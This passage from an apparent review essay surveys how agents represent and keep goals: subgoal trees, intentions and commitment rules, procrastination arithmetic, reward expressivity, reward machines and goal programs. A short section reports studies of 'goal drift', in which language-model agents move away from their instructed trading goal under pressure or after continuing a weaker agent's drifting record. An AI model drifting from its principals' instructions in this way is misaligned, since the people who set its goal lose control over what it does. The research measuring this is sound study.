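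The tree still limits what the agent has to consider, and an agent with limited time may do well to accept a longer route to make planning easier. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility*, argue that people divide up tasks this way, balancing the quality of the solution against the effort of finding it. They report that a model based on this idea explains people's responses in a large experiment. If working out the distances beyond each door took more effort than walking 4 steps, leaving by the nearest door would be a reasonable policy.

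A defender could also argue that the lines of the tree should mean "for the sake of", since each subgoal in means-ends analysis came with a reason. *Reaching Into the Unknown* (Gozli and Dolcini, 2018) goes further and treats higher and lower goals as integral parts of the same action. Driving home and walking home achieve the same higher goal, but they are different actions. On this view, a higher goal consists partly in how the lower goals are related, such as which of them exclude each other, rather than being a separate thing that directs them from outside. This is a richer idea of a goal's unity, but it depends mostly on the relation "for the sake of", and a line between two boxes doesn't explain what makes that relation hold.

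### Doing without goal nodes

If the tree doesn't unify the parts by itself, an agent might be able to do without a tree. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) argue that people do so in routine tasks such as making coffee. Most earlier models of routine action contained a hierarchy of *schemas*, or stored routines, with a separate unit for each. Cooper and Shallice's 2000 model had a schema for making coffee, lower schemas for parts of the task such as adding sugar, and goal nodes that controlled how activity passed from one level to the next.

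Such a hierarchy has the same trouble with partly overlapping subtasks as options have with picking up a pencil. For instance, a waiter may have three regular customers who take zero, one and two scoops of sugar in their coffee. A single "add sugar" schema can't vary with the customer, and three separate schemas would capture almost nothing the routines have in common.

Botvinick and Plaut instead used a recurrent neural network, in which part of the input at each step is the network's internal state from the step before. The rest of the input describes the object the network is looking at and the object in its hand. The output is an action, such as picking something up, pouring, or looking at the spoon. They trained it on four versions of a coffee-making task, with the sugar from a packet or a bowl and the cream added before or after the sugar. One version has 37 steps. They also trained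 it on tea-making and on 267 single-step examples of sensible actions with the objects.

The network had to keep track of which drink it was making, because the steps for adding sugar were the same in both tasks. A cue for coffee or tea could appear at the start but not at any later step. The network learned to perform the steps of each task in a proper order. Its internal state carried information about both the current step and the larger task, with no separate unit for either. When Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to this state, the network made mistakes like those of distracted people. With more noise, its mistakes were like those of patients with apraxia, a disorder that disrupts sequences of actions with objects.

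A later experiment supported part of this account. Botvinick and Bylsma had people make coffee repeatedly and interrupted them often. As the network's behaviour had led them to expect, people made more mistakes after an interruption in the middle of a subtask than after one at its end, even though the mistakes tend to happen between subtasks. This suggests that people's sense of where they are in a task can fade and recover, but it doesn't show that people have no representation of the goal.

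In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) defend the older view that schemas and goals help to cause what people do. Botvinick and Plaut hold that goals and schemas only describe routine behaviour. A model with a goal node for sweetening the coffee can treat the sugar packet and the sugar bowl as two ways to get the same result, and it can skip the step if someone has already added sugar. Botvinick and Plaut's network learned to use both because both appeared in its training, but no part of it represents them as means to the same end.

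Goal nodes also have problems. As Botvinick and Plaut point out, Cooper and Shallice's earlier model stipulates that a schema stays active until its subgoals are achieved, but doesn't explain how the system recognises that they have been. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) reply to Cooper and Shallice's 2006 criticisms in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, arguing that the criticisms mistake superficial details of one network for basic faults in the theory.

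Part of the disagreement is about how much behaviour counts as routine. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances and chose actions based on more than which steps had gone together before. These results are hard to explain if a routine is only a learned sequence. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* criticises the 2004 network for learning in an implausible way and failing to account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour. It proposes letting a network learn from rewards. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, also keep a recurrent network but connect it to a system for deliberate control.

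How the network learned also matters for unity. At each step of training, a learning procedure compared its action with the correct one and adjusted its connections. The sequences it copied were already coherent because the people who wrote them intended them to produce a cup of coffee. The network shows that an agent can produce well-organised behaviour without a node for the goal, but it is less clear that the network itself does anything for the sake of the coffee.

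Brain recordings offer another kind of evidence. El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained mice to visit four rewarded places in a maze in a fixed order and then start again. The places changed from one task to the next, but the four-step loop stayed the same. The mice learned the loop well enough to head from the fourth place back to the first on their first round of a new task.

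Most of the neurons recorded in the medial frontal cortex tracked the mouse's progress towards its next reward. Some fired early in a stretch between two rewards, some in the middle and some near the end. When the stretch was longer, their activity spread out to fit. Some of these neurons also fired at a fixed point in the task after a particular step, and together they held the sequence of steps to come. The researchers found no explicit code for progress through the whole sequence.

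These results count against the idea that goals exist only in an observer's description, at least in this task, because the neurons respond to how close the mouse is to a goal. But the results don't support a tree with the whole task at the top, because the order of the four goals was spread over many cells. The task also differs from the robot's, because each of the four places gave the mouse its own reward. The mouse had no need to visit one place for the sake of another, whereas the robot fetches a key so that it can reach the exit.

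## Keeping the same goal over time

A tree of subgoals shows how the steps of a plan fit together, but the agent also has to stick to the plan long enough to carry it out. Suppose a woman has a tax return due on Friday, and on Sunday she decides to do it on Monday. By Monday morning she may no longer want to, and a list of the steps won't stop her from doing something else.

### Intentions as commitments

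In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that her decision gives her an intention, which, unlike her earlier desire to have the return finished, will control what she does on Monday unless something makes her reconsider. She stops asking whether to do the return on Monday and starts asking how, so she looks for her receipts. When a friend suggests lunch on Monday, she says no without weighing lunch against the return, because lunch doesn't fit her plan. If the tax office's website is down in the morning, she tries again in the afternoon.

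On this view, people need intentions partly because they have limited time to think. Someone who reconsidered every decision whenever a new option came up would have little time left to act. But people who keep to their intentions will sometimes miss a better option.

This also suggests how to answer the question of whether the mouse that hid from a noise and came out ten minutes later had resumed its old goal or acquired a new one. The goal is the old one if a commitment to getting the cheese lasted through the interruption and sent the mouse back into the maze, and a new one if the smell of cheese just made it hungry again, though the mouse might behave identically in both cases.

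### When an agent may drop a goal

Computer scientists have tried to turn Bratman's account into exact rules. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, define a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that p if

- it wants p to become true and believes that p isn't true yet, and
- it will not drop the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

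The robot in the corridor might have a persistent goal of holding the key. Under this definition, it would keep trying to get the key even after a passer-by had opened the door. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow a weaker commitment, which the agent may drop when it believes that some further condition holds. If that condition is "the door is open", the robot can drop its goal once it believes the door is open.

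Cohen and Levesque build intentions out of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treat belief, desire and intention as three separate attitudes, which is what "BDI" stands for. They can then describe different kinds of agent by changing only the rule for keeping an intention. Slightly simplified, the rule for a *single-minded* agent is

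INTEND(◇p) → INTEND(◇p) U [BEL(p) or not BEL(◇p is possible)],

where ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". The agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer believes that it can. The other two strategies differ in the second way out:

| Strategy | Besides believing it has succeeded, what ends the intention | If the only key falls down a well |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | The robot keeps trying to get the key |
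| Single-minded | The agent no longer believes success is possible | It gives up when it learns what happened |
| Open-minded | The agent no longer has the result as a goal | It gives up then too, because an agent's goals must be ones it believes it can achieve |

An open-minded robot would also stop trying to get a key within easy reach if it no longer wanted the key. Rao and Georgeff suggest mixing the strategies, for example by being open-minded about ends but single-minded about means.

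Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this. With the key down the well, that belief would be false. The proof doesn't even require the agent to act on its intention, and Rao and Georgeff admit that this makes the result less useful than one would like. They also prove a more useful result, that a single-minded agent will achieve its goal if it does only what it intends, keeps its relevant beliefs along the way, and has true beliefs.

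Rao and Georgeff also object that in Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent has as a goal everything it believes to be inevitable. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this always hurts, would therefore have the pain as a goal. They avoid this by allowing the patient's goals to be compatible with situations she believes are impossible, such as a painless filling. But their agents still intend everything that follows logically from what they intend, which no real agent could work out.

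None of these rules connects a subgoal to the goal it serves. Khan and Lespérance add this connection in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*. In their example, an agent wants, in order of priority, to always be rich, to get a PhD one day and to always be happy. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with either of the other two. We find the goals she will pursue by going down the list and adding each goal that is possible and consistent with those already chosen. She therefore pursues wealth and happiness, while the PhD remains an inactive goal. If she then goes bankrupt and can no longer always be rich, the PhD becomes active and happiness becomes inactive.

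Suppose that, before the bankruptcy, she decides to work hard in order to be rich. Khan and Lespérance add "be rich and work hard" to the list, rather than "work hard" alone, at a lower priority than "be rich". When an agent drops a goal, she loses every entry that implies it, so dropping "be rich" removes both entries. If she has also decided to be energetic in order to work hard, the list also contains "be rich, work hard and be energetic". Dropping "work hard" then removes both longer entries but leaves "be rich". Each subgoal is thus stored with the goal it serves, unlike "fetch the key" in a planner's recipe. A later version, *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010), lets the agent insert a new goal at any priority instead of always at the bottom.

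Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their agents are less committed than Bratman's. After the bankruptcy, the agent stops pursuing happiness, although she hasn't achieved it, found it impossible, or decided to drop it. She works out the best set of goals again after every event, as if thinking took no time or effort.

### Bold and cautious agents

Thinking takes time, and a rule for when to drop a goal doesn't specify how often an agent should check whether to drop it. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles and holes. Holes appear and disappear at random, and the agent scores points by reaching them before they vanish. A *bold* agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied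 how fast the world changed relative to the agent and compared each agent's score with the highest score possible.

The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because they noticed sooner that a hole was gone or a better one had appeared.

For example, suppose a hole is six squares away and making a plan takes as long as one move. A bold agent plans once and arrives at step 7. A cautious agent plans before every move and arrives at step 12. But if the hole disappears after step 3, the cautious agent detects the change when it plans again at step 5, while the bold agent keeps moving to the now-empty square and detects it only after step 7.

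The best degree of commitment therefore depends on the environment. Kinny and Georgeff found that it also depends on how much the agent knows and how reliably its actions work. Their results support Bratman's claim that an agent with limited time can gain by not reconsidering a decision, but the gain disappears if the world changes quickly enough.

### Doing it on Monday

Sripada defends a more radical view in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025), that agents don't need commitments at all. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) summarises this view, *valuationism*, as the claim that an agent consults the values of its options at each decision, and that intentions explain little. A long project is then a series of immediate choices, held together because the agent's values and beliefs about the world stay much the same from one choice to the next. The corridor robot that interrupted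 an option whenever a better one came up worked in roughly this way.

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges this view with a case like that of the tax return. An agent has to do something burdensome by the end of the week and can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but each delay raises the risk that something will prevent it. The abstract gives no numbers, so suppose that doing the return has a disutility of 5 and that the risk added by each day's delay has a disutility of 1. The agent gives any future disutility a weight of 0.7, however far off it is.

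On Sunday, every option is in the future. Doing the return on Monday looks like a cost of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and leaving it until Friday looks like 0.7 × (5 + 4) = 6.3, so the agent prefers Monday. But on Monday, doing it now costs the full 5, while doing it on Tuesday looks like 0.7 × (5 + 1) = 4.2, so the agent waits. It faces the same two numbers each day through Thursday and each time decides to wait one more day. The return is therefore left until Friday, even though on Monday the agent would rather have done it at once than left it that long (5 against 6.3).

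An agent that forms an intention on Sunday and doesn't reconsider it on Monday avoids all this. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* cites psychological studies in which people in such situations do plan the task and carry it out early in the week.

The problem arises both from how the agent weights the future and from its choosing again each day. With the discount factor used in reinforcement learning, a cost loses the same fraction of its weight with each extra day of delay, so the agent's ranking doesn't flip. If γ is 0.95 per day, waiting until Tuesday has a discounted cost of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 on Monday, and the agent does the return at once. But people's preferences often do flip when a temptation is close, so a theory of human agency needs a way to handle these reversals.

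The abstract rejects three replies from reinforcement learning, mainly because none of them uses memory to maintain a commitment. It only outlines its objections, but the example shows where each reply has difficulty.

One reply is that people's choices reveal what they really prefer, so if she did the return on Monday, the cost must have been lower than we assumed. On this view, nobody can resist a temptation, because whatever a person does is what she most wanted at the time. The view also can't predict her choice, because we would have to see what she did before we could say whether the cost was 5 or less than 4.2.

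According to another reply, the agent can calculate how the risk mounts up, or adopt a general policy of doing such things early. Calculation limits the delay to one day. An agent that predicts its own choices can reason back from Friday. It will wait on Thursday, since 4.2 is less than 5, and on Wednesday, since 0.7 × (5 + 2) = 4.9 is also less than 5. Waiting on Tuesday would therefore mean waiting until Friday, which the agent weighs at 0.7 × (5 + 3) = 5.6, so it acts on Tuesday. On Sunday it wanted to do the return on Monday, but on Monday it will still wait, because it knows that it will act on Tuesday. A policy of acting early would get it to act on Monday only if it didn't weigh the policy against the pleasure of waiting, and a policy that the agent doesn't reconsider in this way is hard to tell from an intention.

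The third reply uses *successor representations*, which are stored predictions of the states likely to follow from the present one. By simulating the task beforehand, the agent might join its steps into a single chunk, much like an option. But on Monday, starting the chunk immediately still costs 5, and starting it the next day still appears to cost 4.2. If the chunk were already running on Sunday night and the agent couldn't interrupt it, she would do the return, but the chunk would then again serve as an intention.

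The case is therefore strong against an agent that considers only the next choice, and weaker against one that can predict itself.

Reinforcement learning also provides an objection to Bratman. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. An agent that plans this way can't choose an end before looking for the means, because it learns how good an end is by simulating the actions that lead to it. This is plausible for a choice between two routes, but it doesn't show that the agent keeps comparing ends after picking one.

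### Why people hold on to their goals

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that just choosing a goal makes people more likely to stay with it. In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some saw the costs before choosing and others only afterwards. Those who saw them afterwards tended to stick with their choice. They hadn't yet put any effort into it, so the "sunk cost" explanation, that people hate to waste what they have already spent, can't account for this.

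In another experiment, people worked towards a goal step by step while the value of that goal and of its alternatives kept changing, so they sometimes had good reason to switch. As they got further, they paid less attention to information about the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed people were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

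Holton and colleagues propose three benefits that could make such stubbornness worthwhile, even if it loses points in the laboratory. First, it saves effort, because someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can ignore every other recipe in the shop. Second, a fixed goal can protect her from passing temptations, such as the takeaway next door, although the review calls this a relatively unexplored area. The third benefit is motivation. A person may play football to see friends and keep fit, but she decides where to kick the ball by trying to win.

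These benefits suggest different mechanisms. A goal might filter out alternatives, as Bratman's intentions do, or it might add a bonus to the value of every action that serves it. A valuationist can easily accept a bonus. The finding that people stop noticing alternatives fits a filter better, and *Beyond Deliberation* argues that value alone can't do the filtering, because a commitment may exclude an option the agent would value highly.

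In a task with several stages, people tended to choose a goal by habit, based on what had been rewarded before, and then plan flexibly how to reach it. At least for that task, this is closer to Bratman's order than to the claim that deciding and planning happen together. If the two were completely separate, it would be hard to explain how people give up a goal, so Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare progress on their current goal with a stored standard and consider alternatives only when it falls short. Animals seem to decide when to leave a patch of food in a similar way. An agent that works like this is neither bold nor cautious, because it keeps checking its current goal without reopening the whole choice.

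Keeping a goal over time may therefore involve both commitment and valuation. In *Decision-Making and Goals*, Carruthers (2025) argues that pleasure and displeasure are the common currency of all decisions, but that the goals and intentions these decisions produce are real.

*Beyond Deliberation* combines the two views in another way and raises a difficulty for both. A woman intends to pursue a certain career. Months later, without having reconsidered or learned anything decisive, she finds that the plan no longer motivates her. The paper proposes that memory changes an intention while she isn't thinking about it. Replaying past disappointments lowers its value, and its content becomes more abstract, so that "this job" turns into "a job of this kind". A similar job elsewhere, which her intention used to rule out, is now acceptable. Whether she still has the same goal depends on how much of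 its content has to stay fixed. Tenenbaum, in *Precis of rational powers in action*, points out that people's long-term ends are never fully specified in advance, so an end must be able to stay the same while some of its details change.

### Goal drift in language models

An AI agent built on a language model usually gets its goal as a written instruction at the start of its work. The instruction stays the same, but the agent's behaviour can move away from it, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving agents in a simulated stock-trading task an explicit goal and then exposing them to pressure towards competing ones. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that such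 models process). All the models drifted to some degree, and they drifted more as they became more likely to continue the patterns in the growing record of their work.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, which largely resisted the pressure. But many of them drifted when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. These models could still read the original instruction, so they still had a representation of the goal, but it no longer controlled what they did.

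## Goals as rewards, formulas and programs

A designer could write down a goal as a tree of subgoals, a number for each experience, a logical formula, a target location or a short computer program. Abel and Ho suggest comparing these formats as linguists compare languages, by separating *syntax* from *semantics*. The syntax of a goal is its form, including the rules for building complicated goals from simple ones. Its semantics is what the form stands for, which they take to be a preference for some ways of behaving over others.

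Two goals can differ in form but favour roughly the same behaviour, just as "Ann sold Bob the car" and "Bob bought the car from Ann" differ in syntax but describe the same event. For example, a woman might aim to eat out less or to cook at home more. Abel and Ho point out that the second goal is easier to plan with, because she can start from a single dish instead of all the restaurants she might avoid.

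This distinction suggests one test for whether a goal has stayed the same. If she replaces the first aim with the second and still prefers the same ways of behaving, she has kept her goal and changed only its form. But whether the two aims favor the same behavior depends on her circumstances. If a friend starts bringing her dinner, for example, she can eat out less without cooking more.

### The reward hypothesis

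Reinforcement learning usually expresses a goal as a reward function. Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Rewards, like utilities, have meaning only through the preferences they represent. Testing the hypothesis therefore means asking whether every preference that could count as a goal has a reward function that represents it.

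Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. In the simplest version, Alice sorts Bob's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses her task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible total and all the others earn less. It must also be *Markov*, meaning that each reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state. They prove that in some environments, some sets of acceptable policies have no such reward function. Abel and Ho later restate the theorem as if it held in every environment, which is too strong, because in an environment with only one state Alice can reward the acceptable actions.

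In one example of the problem, a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a lounge, playing either jazz or folk in each room. Its owner wants different music in the two rooms but doesn't mind which room gets which.

The music doesn't affect where the robot goes, so every policy visits the rooms equally often. If the robot starts in the kitchen and γ is 0.9, the discounted number of visits to the kitchen is a = 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. For the lounge, it is b = 0.9 + 0.9³ + …, or about 4.74. Writing K for the kitchen, L for the lounge and r for the reward, and listing the kitchen's music first, the four policies have these values:

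- V(jazz, folk) = a·r(K, jazz) + b·r(L, folk)
- V(folk, jazz) = a·r(K, folk) + b·r(L, jazz)
- V(jazz, jazz) = a·r(K, jazz) + b·r(L, jazz)
- V(folk, folk) = a·r(K, folk) + b·r(L, folk)

The owner accepts the first two policies and rejects the last two. Each pair contains the same four terms, so the two pairs have the same total value. Suppose both acceptable policies earn the highest possible value, v. The values of the two unacceptable policies then add up to 2v, and since neither can earn more than v, each must earn exactly v. Any reward function that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Letting the acceptable policies differ slightly in value doesn't help, because two numbers can't both be larger than each of two others with the same sum.

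*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition for a Markov reward to express a goal. The acceptable policies must be exactly those that choose an allowed action in every state, where the actions allowed in one state don't depend on the choices made in others. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test because an agent could combine two acceptable policies by going north from one square and east from the next, which breaks the rule. A Markov reward also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would then be optimal too.

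Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The problem therefore arises outside specially constructed examples, although a random set of policies may not resemble anything a person would want. They provide an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward function or determining that none exists. But the designer has to know which environment the agent will be in, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

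The owner of the musical robot can solve her problem by recording in the state what the robot played last and giving a reward of 1 whenever the music changes. This is the same fix as adding "door open" or "door shut" to the state of the mouse's maze. She could also use two rewards, one for jazz and one for folk, and require a minimum of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies rewards with several dimensions, which can express some tasks that a single reward can't.

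### Which preferences fit a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) express goals as preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They object that defining a goal as a list of acceptable policies would leave the agent little to work out. An agent can have preferences over histories before it knows anything about its environment, and it then has to find a policy that leads to the histories it prefers. Because outcomes are often uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which give each history a probability.

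Their result uses four axioms from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Here, the outcomes are an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If you prefer the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, you prefer the apple to the chocolate. |
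| Independence | If you prefer the apple to the banana, you also prefer a coin toss for the apple or the chocolate to a coin toss for the banana or the chocolate. |
| Continuity | If the banana ranks between the other two, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. We could already turn such a utility into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility after each experience. But that reward might depend on everything that had happened before. To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility u, it requires that

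u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where t is a single experience, A and B are two ways things could continue, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. Putting the same experience in front of both continuations may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

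for every history h. This is the familiar discounted total, except that the discount may vary from one experience to another.

The owner's taste in music violates the fifth axiom. Let A be jazz in the lounge and B be folk in the lounge. If the robot has just played jazz in the kitchen, she prefers B, so u(B) must be greater than u(A). If it has just played folk, she prefers A, so u(A) must be greater than u(B), and no function u can satisfy both conditions.

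Other preferences violate independence. Suppose a taxi driver wants to earn as much as possible while using no more than 6 litres of fuel a day on average. Plan A earns 100 a day and uses 4 litres, and plan B earns 200 and uses 8. She prefers A because B exceeds the limit. But if she tosses a coin each morning and stays at home on tails, plan A earns 50 and uses 2 litres on average, and plan B earns 100 and uses 4. Both are now within the limit, so she prefers B. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can violate continuity too.

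Their theorem specifies which preferences fit a Markov reward, but a defender of the reward hypothesis would still have to argue that only these preferences count as goals. That claim is hard to accept in the taxi driver's case, because staying within a budget is an ordinary thing to want. It is easier to accept in another of Abel and colleagues' examples, where Alice approves of one policy but not another, although the two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out this preference because both policies lead to the same experiences.

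Markov rewards are attractive mainly because they make planning easier. The agent can calculate values backwards from the end, as we did for the robot in the corridor, without keeping track of how it reached each state. Combining goals is harder because, although we can always add two rewards together, we first have to decide how much each is worth, such as how many minutes of a cleaning robot's time would make up for a scuffed wall. Tasse and colleagues have developed an algebra that instead combines goals with "and", "or" and "not". It works for ordinary rewards under a few extra assumptions.

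### Formulas and reward machines

The owner could avoid numbers altogether by writing her goal in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With □ for "always" and ○ for "at the next step", her goal is

□(jazz → ○folk) ∧ □(folk → ○jazz).

In words, the formula is "always, if jazz is playing, folk plays at the next step; and always, if folk is playing, jazz plays at the next step." The robot changes rooms at every step, so both acceptable policies satisfy the formula and both unacceptable ones violate it.

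Formulas are easy to combine. If the owner also wants the robot to stay out of the nursery, she can add "∧ □¬nursery", where ¬ means "not". But the syntax also lets her write a goal that the robot can't achieve, such as "always jazz, and eventually folk".

A formula is also either true or false of a whole run. A robot that repeats a style once in a year fails as completely as one that plays only jazz. A designer can ask the agent to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, but this doesn't help if the robot has a small chance of error at every step. Over an endless run it will almost certainly make a mistake, so every policy has zero probability of satisfying the formula, and the agent has no reason to prefer the careful ones.

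A *reward machine*, a format that Toro Icarte and colleagues developed, can give credit along the way. It is a small set of memory states, with rules for how each event changes the memory and what reward it earns. After the first song, the musical robot needs only two memory states:

| Memory | If the robot plays jazz | If the robot plays folk |
|---|---|---|
| Last song was jazz | Reward 0, memory stays the same | Reward 1, memory changes to "folk" |
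| Last song was folk | Reward 1, memory changes to "jazz" | Reward 0, memory stays the same |

If we combine the two rooms with the two memory states, we get an ordinary Markov decision process with four states. The reward is now Markov, so the robot can use standard methods for planning and learning.

The memory required is a larger problem. A robot that has to collect ten objects in any order must remember which ones it already has, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states for every position it could be in. A machine with finitely many memory states also can't count without limit. It could check that the robot alternates between jazz and folk, but not that the two have come up equally often over a run of any length.

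### One agent with many goals

So far, each agent has had one goal for as long as it learns. If the owner of a delivery robot wants parcels taken to a hundred different rooms, training a separate policy for each room would be wasteful. A *goal-conditioned* agent learns one policy that takes the goal as an input:

π(action | state, goal).

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal for such an agent as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is an *embedding*, a compact code for the goal, and R is an *achievement function*, which measures progress towards it. For the delivery robot, z could be the coordinates (3, 5), and R could be 1 when the robot is within a metre of that point and 0 otherwise. To send the robot to another room, the owner changes only the coordinates.

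The embedding is the goal's syntax, and by itself it is just a code. Colas and colleagues explain that it gets its meaning from the achievement function, which determines what counts as success, and from the policy, which determines what the agent does when it receives the code. These two meanings can differ, for example if the robot has learned to go to (5, 3) whenever it receives (3, 5), but its achievement function counts reaching (3, 5) as success.

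The goals a goal-conditioned agent can express depend on its embeddings. Coordinates can specify a place but not an order of visits. An image can show how a scene should look, but it also includes details that may not matter. A sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one" can omit those details and join goals with "and" or "or", provided the agent has learned what the words mean. Coordinates are harder to combine, since the average of two rooms' coordinates may be a point inside a wall.

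Training on many goals takes more experience than training on one, but the agent can apply what it learns about one goal to others. A run that misses room 12 may end in room 14, and the agent can use it as an example of how to reach room 14. In the standard version, engineers choose the goals and write the achievement functions. Colas and colleagues are mainly interested in *autotelic* agents, which invent their own goals and must also learn to represent them and judge whether they have achieved them.

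### Games as programs

People invent goals that are much richer than a target location. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, represent such goals as programs that take a record of what someone did and return a score. For instance, a simple throwing game might be

score = number of times (hold a ball, then let it fly, then it comes to rest in the bin).

To collect real examples, the researchers put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated the resulting 98 games by hand into a programming language they had designed for the purpose. Each program describes how the game is played and scored, and may also describe how to set up the room and when the game ends.

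The programs made it possible to compare the games part by part. People drew on common sense about objects when they made up games. Their games mostly had the player throw balls and stack blocks, and none involved stacking balls. People also reused the same parts. Of the 126 structures in the programs, the five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model to invent new games. It scores each program on 89 features, such as its length, whether its parts refer to one another and whether players have ever managed the actions it requires. They trained the feature weights so that the human games scored higher than about 100,000 copies in which they had randomly replaced part of the program. The model then repeatedly altered and recombined programs, keeping the best it found for each of 2,000 types of game. The human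 games covered only 47 of these types.

A hundred people rated a selection of the games without knowing where they came from. When the model's games were of the same type as a human game, their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the human games on any of seven questions, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. In one such pair, the goal of the human game was to build a tower of blocks, and the goal of the model's game was to place three blocks side by side on top of a taller one. Games of types that no person had invented got lower ratings for fun, clarity and human-likeness, even after the researchers left out the ten with the lowest scores from the model. But the raters often disagreed, so the study could have missed small differences between the model's games and people's.

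Writing a goal as a program doesn't make it a single coherent goal, because a programming language lets us join any two conditions, just as a tree lets us put any two tasks under the same heading. One of the less successful games combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks. Each part made sense, and a single score covered both, but the parts didn't seem to belong to the same game. To get more coherent games, Davidson and colleagues had to add features that measured how well the parts fitted together, and the games became worse when they removed these features.

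Programs can express order, repetition, counting and almost any scoring rule, and are easy to combine because one program can contain another. Some goals are still hard to write as programs, such as "I want to do well in school", an example from Davidson and colleagues that doesn't specify exactly what to count. Programs can also be hard to plan with. An agent may have to remember a great deal about the past to know what reward its next action will bring, and a program can describe a game that is impossible to play. Davidson and colleagues check scores by turning each program into a kind of reward machine, but their study is about inventing goals and doesn't establish how well an agent could learn to achieve them.

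### Goals that determine the states

All these formats start with a description of the world, with its rooms, songs or blocks, and then add a goal. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, reverse this order and argue that the goal determines which situations an agent needs to tell apart. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants a drink may count very different objects as cups.

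Suppose you can walk to the park by six routes. If all you want is to get there, you can treat all six as one group. If you also want coffee, you need two groups, one for the routes that pass your favourite café and one for the rest. Amir and colleagues call such groups *telic states*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. They formally define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, much as Bowling and colleagues do, and a telic state contains all the distributions that are equally good under that ranking.

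This format can express any goal that ranks experiences consistently, including the taxi driver's budget and the owner's taste in music. Adding a wish usually splits the existing groups into smaller ones, as the wish for coffee did, so the number of telic states can grow quickly. The agent also has to rank the new groups. For example, someone who wants both coffee and a short walk has to choose between a long route with coffee and a short one without.

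Amir and colleagues measure how hard a telic state is to reach by how far the agent would have to change its behaviour. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose you now pass the café on 20% of your walks and want to pass it on 80%. The smallest change that achieves this has a divergence of

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

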